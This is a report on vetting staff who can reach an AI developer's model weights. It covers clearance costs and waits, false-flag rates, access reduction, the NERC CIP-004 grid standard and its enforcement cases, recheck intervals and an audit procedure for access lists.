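A Secret investigation costs about a thirteenth as much as a Top Secret one, but the applicant waits only 46 fewer days. The difference in waiting time is small because the investigation takes less than half of the wait for either clearance. ClearanceJobs reports that officials then take an average of 126 days to decide a Top Secret case and 117 days to decide a Secret one. A developer that moves staff to a lighter check will therefore save money, but it may save little time unless it has enough people to judge the results.

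Some waits are also much longer than the average. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives an average investigation phase for high-risk positions of 82 days across all cases, but 67 days for the fastest 90 per cent. The slowest tenth must therefore have averaged about 217 days, or seven months, before anyone started to judge the results.

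These statistics have been unreliable in the past. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, analysed timeliness data for the third quarter of fiscal year 2024. Its report *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86 per cent of the data were inaccurate, mostly because the calculation method understated the wait. Officials said they had corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards, so the recent figures may be more accurate.

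A developer can estimate the yearly cost of delay with this formula:

Delay cost = n × (w ÷ 365) × c × (1 − u)

Here n is the number of new people who need the check each year, w is the wait in days, c is the annual cost of employing one person, and u is the share of their normal work they can do while waiting.

If a fifth of the 600 people in option B leave each year, the developer has to vet 120 replacements. This example sets c at $215,000, an estimate from the job-board article *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs*, which adds other employment costs to the average wage of information security analysts around Washington. AI researchers usually cost much more. If newcomers can do 80 per cent of their work while they wait 243 days, the delay costs about $28,600 per person, or $3.4 million a year for all 120. The checks themselves cost about $0.7 million. If newcomers could do only half of their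 work, the delay would cost about $8.6 million.

The wait can therefore matter far more than the price of the check, but a faster investigation alone would not help this developer much. According to ClearanceJobs, the investigation takes only 97 of the 243 days. If newcomers can do 80 per cent of their work while they wait, paying double for the check to halve the investigation time would cost an extra $5,890 per person and save about $5,700 in delay costs. Halving the 126 days that officials take to decide would save about $7,400 per person.

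The US government reduces the burden of delay by letting people start work before the final vetting decision. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of people going through vetting can do this, though only about half of agencies supplied data. The early decision relies on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick database searches. For high-risk positions, it takes an average of 24 days, according to the council.

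If the invented developer did the same, its delay cost under option B would fall from $3.4 million a year to about $0.3 million. But each newcomer would then work for another 219 days before the final decision. With 120 newcomers a year, about 72 of the 600 staff (120 × 219 ÷ 365) would be awaiting a decision at any time. If they had access to the weights, true coverage would be 88 per cent, not 100. The developer could avoid this by starting newcomers on other work and keeping them away from the weights until their checks are complete.

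Some people could never get an official clearance. In a report on bringing outside AI experts into government quickly, LawAI notes that only US citizens can obtain the clearances such work often requires, and that the rules on past drug use may deter or disqualify people from places like Silicon Valley. If 240 of the 600 people with access were not US citizens, a developer that required clearances could cover at most 60 per cent of the 600, unless it removed the others' access. A weaker private check that everyone can take may give better protection overall.

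### What escorting costs

Options A, B and C all leave some people unvetted, and some of them will occasionally need to enter a room that holds weights. The yearly cost of escorting them is:

Escort cost = visits × hours per visit × hourly cost of an escort ÷ visitors per escort

Suppose 40 unvetted contractors each make two three-hour visits a month to the weight hall, for a total of 2,880 visitor-hours a year. If one escort can watch two people and costs $103 an hour (the $215,000 above divided by 2,080 working hours), escorting costs about $148,000 a year.

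Tier 5 checks for the 40 contractors would cost $235,600, so if few of them left, vetting them would become cheaper than escorting them before the end of the second year. However, the developer would then be letting 40 more people into the hall unescorted, which would raise the number of people able to reach the weights from 600 to 640. Avoiding that may be worth the extra cost of escorts.

### Why most flags are false

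Suppose that one person in 1,000 would steal the weights if they could, and that a deep check flags half of these people and 2 per cent of everyone else. The check might flag an honest employee because of debts, an unexplained career gap or a relative who works for a foreign government.

| Option | Real risks among those vetted | Real risks flagged | Honest people flagged | Flagged real risks who can reach the weights |
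|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.06 | 2.4 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 12 | 0.3 |
| C | 1.8 | 0.9 | 36 | 0.23 |
| D | 5 | 2.5 | 100 | 0.3 |

The fractions are averages, so a result of 0.3 means that ten identical companies using option B would flag about three real risks between them.

Option D flags about eight times as many real risks as option B, but no more of those who can reach the weights. The extra 2.2 risks are people who can't reach the weights, if the trace was right. Finding these people may still be useful, since they could steal something else or move to a more sensitive job. But the developer would also flag about 88 more honest people.

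Under every option, only about one flag in 41 points to a real risk. The calculation is:

Chance that a flagged person is a real risk = (s × p) ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

In this formula, p is the share of people who are real risks (0.001), s is the share of them the check flags (0.5), and f is the share of honest people it flags (0.02). With these values, 2.4 per cent of flags would be correct. This result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows. If one person in 100 were a real risk, about one flag in five would be correct.

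A developer that dismissed everyone with a flag would lose about 40 honest employees for each real risk it removed, and some of them might sue. Follow-up interviews would cost little by comparison. At the $1,056 that DCSA charges for an extra interview when a case raises concerns, they would cost about $13,000 under option B and $108,000 under option D. The greater burden falls on the honest people under suspicion, who may have to explain a divorce or a parent's job to their employer.

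### How well vetting predicts insider acts

The flag rates in this example are guesses because there is very little good evidence on real rates. GAO put the US clearance process on its list of high-risk government programmes in 2018, partly because the process lacked measures to assess the quality of investigations. If a government that has vetted millions of people can't reliably measure how good its investigations are, a private company is unlikely to know how often its own checks are right.

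Official statistics mostly measure how much vetting the government does and how quickly. In its 2026 progress report, the Performance Accountability Council judges how well agencies manage risk largely by the share of staff they have enrolled in continuous vetting, which had reached 78 per cent. That share measures coverage, but not how many of those people would have done harm or whether the checks would have stopped them.

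There is better evidence that checks turn up information employers didn't have. The Performance Accountability Council reports that continuous vetting regularly produces alerts about matters that neither the employee nor anyone else had reported. But an undisclosed arrest or debt doesn't show that someone will commit espionage. To learn how well such alerts predict theft, researchers would need to know how many people with them later stole something, and how many thieves had none.

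That data is hard to collect because insiders who steal secrets are rare and some are never caught. People who fail vetting don't get access, so nobody finds out whether they would have abused it. Cases like Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen show that vetting can fail, but they don't show how often it does.

The developer couldn't settle the question from its own experience either. Even if its check were worthless, there would be a 55 per cent chance that none of the 600 people with access to the weights was a real risk. If the check caught half of all real risks, that chance would rise only to 74 per cent. Several years without a theft would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the check worked.

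This uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about paying for option D. The cost of vetting another 4,400 people is known fairly accurately, but the benefit depends on a detection rate that nobody has measured. Vetting the people who can reach the weights is easier to justify, because even a mediocre check may be worth $5,890 when one theft could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### If engineers cut the number with access

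Now suppose engineers close enough indirect routes to cut the number of people with access from 600 to 200. All 120 people with direct access keep it, and three-quarters of the 200 may enter restricted sites. The figures below all use official US prices and assume deep checks.

| Option | Coverage before | Coverage after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | $0.71 million | $0.71 million |
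| B | 100% | 100% | $3.53 million | $1.18 million |
| C | 75% | 75% | $10.60 million | $10.60 million |
| D | 100% | 100% | $29.45 million | $29.45 million |

The change favours option B. It saves $2.36 million on the first round of checks. It also cuts the number of new people to vet each year from 120 to 40, which saves about $2.8 million a year in fees and delay if newcomers wait for the final decision. Option A's coverage triples with no extra checks, though it still leaves out 80 people. Option C gains nothing unless the engineers concentrate on remote access. If they closed only the routes used by the 150 remote staff, option C would cover all of the remaining 450 people.

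Cutting access also reduces the risk more than vetting does in this example. The table shows the chance that at least one person who poses a real risk can still access the weights after the developer removes the people its checks correctly flagged.

| People who can reach the weights | Whom the developer vets | Chance that a real risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | Nobody | 45% |
| 600 | Option A | 42% |
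| 600 | Option C | 31% |
| 600 | Option B or D | 26% |
| 200 | Nobody | 18% |
| 200 | Option B or D | 10% |

The developer would be safer with 200 unvetted people than with 600 vetted ones, unless the check catches more than two-thirds of real risks. It should still vet the 200, but if it has the money and staff for only one of these measures this year, it should probably close routes first.

### If the asset list includes meetings

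If the developer starts again from the original 600 people and adds confidential meetings to its list of critical assets, 1,950 people can reach at least one critical asset. They are the 1,800 people with unescorted entry to its restricted sites, who can all open the doors of the meeting rooms there, and the 150 remote staff who can reach the weights.

| Option | Coverage of the weights | Coverage of the weights and meetings |
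|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 6% |
| B, with its old list | 100% | 31% |
| C | 75% | 92% |
| D | 100% | 100% |

This change favours option C. Option B would need to cover all 1,950 people to get back to 100 per cent, at a cost of $11.5 million for deep checks. It would then cost more than option C and cover nearly the same people. The developer could avoid some of these checks by locking the meeting rooms so that only the people who use them and a few cleaners can get in.

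The developer could also vary the depth of its checks. Giving deep checks to the 600 people who can reach the weights and basic checks to the other 1,350 who can enter the sites would cost $3.8 million. A basic check is unlikely to reveal that someone plans to hide a recorder, so the developer should report its coverage of the weights and of the meetings separately, and state how deep the checks behind each figure were.

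If the developer makes both changes, it needs deep checks for 200 people and basic checks for 1,650. That costs about $1.5 million, less than half the original price of option B, even though the number of people vetted rises from 600 to 1,850.

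## Keeping the list current and auditing it

The worked example counted a company's staff on a single day. Within a week, someone will have joined, someone will have left, and an engineer on a new project will have permissions that the list doesn't reflect. If a developer with 200 people on its vetting list makes four changes a week and gets one in 20 wrong, the list gains about ten mistakes a year. Some of these leave an unvetted person with access, and others waste checks on people who no longer need them.

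North American electricity companies have had to keep lists like this for years, and their regulators publish many of the companies' mistakes. The rule these companies follow is therefore a good model for the routine work of maintaining the list.

### The electricity grid's rule

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. The standard on staff access now in force is *CIP-004-7*, which FERC approved in its *Letter Order Approving Reliability Standards CIP-004-7 and CIP-011-3* (2021).

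The standard's background checks cover people with authorised electronic or unescorted physical access to listed computer systems. The list includes high-impact systems and those medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach. It also includes the firewalls, login servers and door controls that protect them, so an identity administrator needs vetting even without an account on the systems that run the grid.

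| When | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Before access | Confirm identity, check seven years of criminal records, give training and record that the person needs access | Before access starts |
| Repeat check | Do the identity and criminal-record checks again | Within seven years |
| Review of people | Confirm that everyone with live access has an authorisation record | Every calendar quarter |
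| Review of permissions | Confirm that each account's permissions are correct and necessary | Every 15 months |
| Departure | Remove unescorted entry and remote access | Within 24 hours |
| Departure | Remove access to sensitive information about the systems | End of the next day |
| Transfer | Remove access the person no longer needs | End of the day after the company decides this |
| Departure, high-impact systems | Close remaining personal accounts and change shared passwords | Within 30 days |

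The checks are shallow compared with the schemes for AI developers, since they involve no interviews or questions about money or foreign ties, but their timetable is useful.

A new version, CIP-004-8, will become mandatory in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). It is one of the standards that FERC approved in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) to let companies use virtual machines, which are software versions of physical computers. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) notes that companies will have to track these machines and the hardware they share. AI developers have the same problem, because an engineer can create a new virtual machine in minutes and whoever manages the shared hardware may be able to reach everything on it.

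### What to do when something changes

Three people should normally agree before anyone gets access to a critical asset. The applicant's manager explains why the job requires it, the asset's owner approves the particular permission, and a vetting official confirms that the applicant has passed the right check. In a small company one person may own several assets, but nobody should approve their own access.

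The manager should request access for a new hire when offering the job, so that the checks can start early. The new hire can work outside the boundary until the checks are finished. The grid standard requires both the check and the training before access.

Some developers will want to let people start sensitive work before their vetting is complete. The SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.) permits provisional access with "compensating controls" but leaves the details to a separate framework document. A workable rule is that people whose checks are pending may act on a critical asset only while a vetted colleague watches, and that their access ends automatically on a fixed date. Any extension should need approval from someone more senior than the person who first granted access, because managers could otherwise renew it indefinitely.

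When someone moves to a more sensitive role, the request for new permissions should trigger the deeper check. A change of job title is a poor trigger because engineers often change projects without changing titles. The person can keep their existing access during the check, unless it finds a problem that affects that access too.

When someone transfers, managers are more likely to forget the access that the person leaves behind. The grid standard's deadline for removing that access starts only when the company decides that the person no longer needs it, so a company can put off the decision indefinitely without missing the deadline. A developer can avoid this by setting an end date for the old permissions when it approves the transfer. Two weeks is usually enough for a handover.

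Developers need a rule for emergencies that staff can follow at any hour. The grid standard lets companies skip the usual authorisation and training during "CIP Exceptional Circumstances", but it states no such exception for the background check. A developer could similarly let a named duty officer admit someone without the usual signatures. If the person admitted is unvetted, a vetted employee who understands the work should stay with them. The permission should expire within hours, and the next day somebody who wasn't involved should review what the person did.

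A new model can make the list wrong even if nobody changes jobs. Suppose tests show that a model in training is dangerous enough to need the strictest protection, and 300 people can already open its files. If only 80 of them have passed the deepest check, the developer should suspend access for the other 220 that day, since it can't vet that many people overnight, and restore each person's access when they pass.

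It is better to plan for this before training starts. If the developer expects the model to cross the threshold, it can restrict the files from the beginning and vet the people who will work on them during the months of training. The executive responsible for safety policy should decide when a model becomes sensitive, and the security team should then find every saved copy. If the developer later publishes the weights, they come off the asset list, and some people can come off the vetting list.

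A new or altered site needs a similar review before it opens. Someone should walk round with the plans and check which doors each badge will open once the walls are in place. The site's security manager can then approve the boundary, but only after the owners of the assets inside have agreed to the list of people who may enter.

When someone leaves, even 24 hours is too long to take to remove their access to model weights, because a terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second. If the company is dismissing someone who can reach the weights, it should cut off their access before or during the meeting in which it tells them. Someone who resigns may work for several more weeks, so their manager should decide on the day they give notice which permissions they still need.

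### How grid companies' lists have gone wrong

Regulators' published cases show how easily these procedures fail. Most of the cases involve older versions of the standard, some of which allowed seven days, rather than 24 hours, to remove access. The cases include only detected violations, so they can't show how common each mistake is.

White & Case's *NERC Case Notes* describes a company whose parent company took down a fence, merging three separate areas into one. Eight people could then reach equipment in the firewall cage without authorisation, and 18 could reach the equipment that controlled the doors. All of them had valid background checks, and the regulator considered the risk minimal. But the company had not approved them for those areas, and nobody had compared the badge list with the new layout.

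Many other failures happen because news of a departure doesn't reach the people who control access. In another case described by White & Case, the power company took about 36 hours to remove a worker's access, missing the 24-hour deadline, because a supplier reported the departure too late. The supplier emailed news of another departure to the wrong address while the company was closed for Thanksgiving. The contract had an outdated clause that didn't say how to report departures.

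These delays were short compared with some that Mike Hattery has seen as a lawyer at ReliabilityFirst, one of the grid's regional enforcement bodies. In *Enforcement Explained*, he says companies have sometimes learned months later that a supplier had fired someone with access, even where the contract required prompt notice. He suggests asking suppliers for an updated staff list every day. He also suggests a weekly review of which suppliers' workers haven't used their access, which doesn't depend on the supplier remembering to report anything.

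Automation helps, but it can fail. In a penalty notice, NERC (2010) described a company whose supervisors hadn't told the badge office about departures. As a backup, the company also sent personnel records to its badge system once a day. In another case from that year, described in White & Case's *NERC Case Notes*, access records failed to synchronise, and people kept their access for one to three months after leaving. A developer should have the system raise an alarm when an update doesn't arrive, since otherwise a broken link looks the same as a week with no departures.

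Collecting a departing worker's badge isn't enough. One contractor gave hers to her employer when she left, but the electricity company didn't cancel the badge's electronic access on time, according to White & Case. Removing access but forgetting to update the list is less dangerous. White & Case's *NERC FFT Reports* describes a company that removed a cleaner's access on time but left the cleaner on its list, so anyone using the list to calculate coverage would have got the wrong answer.

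Checks can also expire unnoticed. White & Case reports that one company found seven people whose background checks were more than seven years old. The company had no clear process for tracking expiry dates, and it left their access in place while it renewed the checks.

The same collection describes a small municipal power company that gave five employees access without filling in request forms. Its quarterly review was supposed to compare those forms with the list of people who had access, so it couldn't work without them. An outside audit found the problem, and the regulator said it would have lasted longer without the audit. An AI developer that records approvals in chat messages could easily have the same problem.

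### How often to repeat the checks

The grid standard requires a new check every seven years. Under the SL5 standard, the interval runs from 18 months at the lowest of its five levels, SenL-1, to 13 months at the highest, SenL-5. If someone's circumstances change at a random point between checks, the next check will come half an interval later on average.

| Rule | Interval | Average delay before the next check |
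|---|---|---|
| Grid standard | 84 months | 42 months |
| SL5 standard, SenL-1 | 18 months | 9 months |
| SL5 standard, SenL-5 | 13 months | 6.5 months |

Linwei Ding's case shows why the difference matters. Google hired him in 2019, and he copied its files for about a year starting in May 2022. A seven-year cycle would not have rechecked him until 2026, but a 13-month cycle would have done so while he was copying or about a month after he stopped. To catch him, the check would have had to cover more than criminal records.

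The SL5 intervals are surprisingly similar across the levels, with checks due every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. A developer with 940 people at SenL-1 and 60 at SenL-5 would have to repeat about 627 checks a year at SenL-1 (940 × 12 ÷ 18) and 55 at SenL-5 (60 × 12 ÷ 13). More than nine-tenths of these repeat checks would be on people with only baseline access. A company not aiming for SL5 could reasonably leave three or more years between checks for those people and spend the time saved on its custodians.

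Short intervals also require fast checks. If a check took 243 days, the recent average for a US Top Secret clearance, a company that renews checks every 13 months would have to start each renewal about five months after the last check finished. The company should start each renewal early enough to finish before the old check expires, and suspend the person's access if the renewal is late.

Thiergart and colleagues also require an earlier check when someone moves to a job at a higher level or when monitoring detects a "triggering event". They leave the list of these events to the separate framework. It could sensibly include an undisclosed second job, unexplained copying of files, an attempt to enter a restricted room and a report that someone is under pressure from abroad. The standard also calls for the company to suspend access when signs of risk appear. Because these signs are often misleading,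 the company should treat the suspension as temporary and set a date to review it.

Companies need to review positions as well as people. The SL5 standard requires a company to review every position's level once a year, and whenever the position's duties or access change significantly. This should catch a job that has become more sensitive while the same person has held it.

### An auditor's test

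An audit should start from what people can do, because reading the list won't show who is missing from it. The auditor shouldn't report to the team that maintains the list. In this invented example, the developer has 2,000 employees and contractors, and its vetting list for one model's weights has 200 names.

1. Export the real permissions and badge records. The auditor takes them directly from the machines that hold the weights, the systems that control those machines and the doors to the weight hall. The records show 185 people with electronic access and 70 with unescorted entry. As 45 people have both, 210 people have access.
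2. Compare them with the vetted list. The auditor matches staff numbers, not names, and finds 188 people on both. Eight of their checks have expired, which leaves 180 people with valid vetting.
3. Count the people who appear on only one. There are 22 people with access who aren't on the list: nine contractors, six employees who changed teams, four people who have left and three newcomers whose checks are pending. Another 12 are on the list but no longer have access.
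4. Trace indirect access for a sample. Of the 2,000 people, 1,778 appear in neither the access records nor the list. The auditor picks 100 of them at random and asks engineers whether each could reach the weights through another account, a change to code or a room. Three could.
5. Check how long removals took. The auditor gets the names of everyone with access who left in the past year from the personnel department and suppliers, and compares their last day with the date on which they lost access.

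After the third step, coverage is 180 ÷ 210, or 86 per cent, although the developer may have believed it was 100 per cent. The fourth step lowers it further. If 3 per cent of the 1,778 people have indirect access, that adds about 53 people, and coverage falls to 180 ÷ 263, or 68 per cent.

That estimate is very rough because it is based on only three people. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for three in 100 runs from about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent, which puts the number of extra people between 11 and about 150 and coverage between 50 and 81 per cent. Even 81 per cent coverage would justify a full trace. The auditor should also check each administrator of the most powerful systems, since a random sample could easily miss them.

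The fifth step produces these results for 40 departures:

| When the person lost access | People |
|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | 28 |
| Later, but within a week | 5 |
| After more than a month | 3 |
| Still has access | 4 |

The company met the deadline in 70 per cent of cases. An auditor who used only the log of completed removals would calculate 78 per cent, because the log covers 36 cases and omits the four people who still have access. For everyone who lost access late, the auditor should also check whether anyone used the account or badge after the person left.

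The developer can automate the first three steps and repeat them every quarter, as the grid standard requires for authorisation records. The trace takes much longer, so once a year may be enough unless the developer has changed its systems or opened a new site. The developer should keep the results confidential, since they show which unvetted people a spy could approach.

When a gap appears, the company should remove the access first and then find out why it happened. NERC's severity scale is a useful guide to how serious the gap is. Failing to check one person before granting access is a lower-severity violation, but failing to check four or more is severe, regardless of the company's size.

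### Signs of a bad definition

Sometimes an audit finds that staff are following the rule carelessly, but sometimes the rule itself is wrong, and enforcing it more strictly will only lead people to find more ways around it.

Many standing exceptions are a common sign that the list or the check needs correcting. If 40 of the 200 people on a list have permission to skip part of the check, either the check is too demanding for their jobs or their jobs don't need the access. When FERC, the US energy regulator, approved the new grid standards in 2026, it was concerned that the wording let companies whose equipment couldn't meet a requirement excuse themselves from it without telling anyone. FERC ordered NERC, which writes the standards, to set criteria for using the exception, make companies report when they use it, and send the commission a yearly report with anonymised totals. A developer can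 do something similar by giving every exception an owner, a reason and an end date, and sending the totals to someone senior.

Long provisional access suggests that the developer has put more people in a tier than it can vet. If the average newcomer spends eight months on temporary permission, the developer is in practice letting people work near the weights for that long without full vetting. It can hire more people to judge the vetting results, or move some jobs out of the tier by removing their access.

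If escorts can't keep up, the boundary probably includes too much everyday work. The visitor log will often show that escorts are overstretched before anyone complains. One escort may have signed for visitors in two rooms at the same time, or a technician's six-hour visit may have an escort recorded for only the first hour. Reminding escorts of their duties won't help if there aren't enough of them.

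An area whose boundary was redrawn just before a deadline deserves the closest look. There may be a good reason for the timing, such as new internal doors that took until then to install. The auditor can check by comparing access records from before and after the change. If 300 people dropped off the vetting list and also lost the ability to reach the weights, the company has reduced its risk, but not if their badges and accounts still work as they did the week before.
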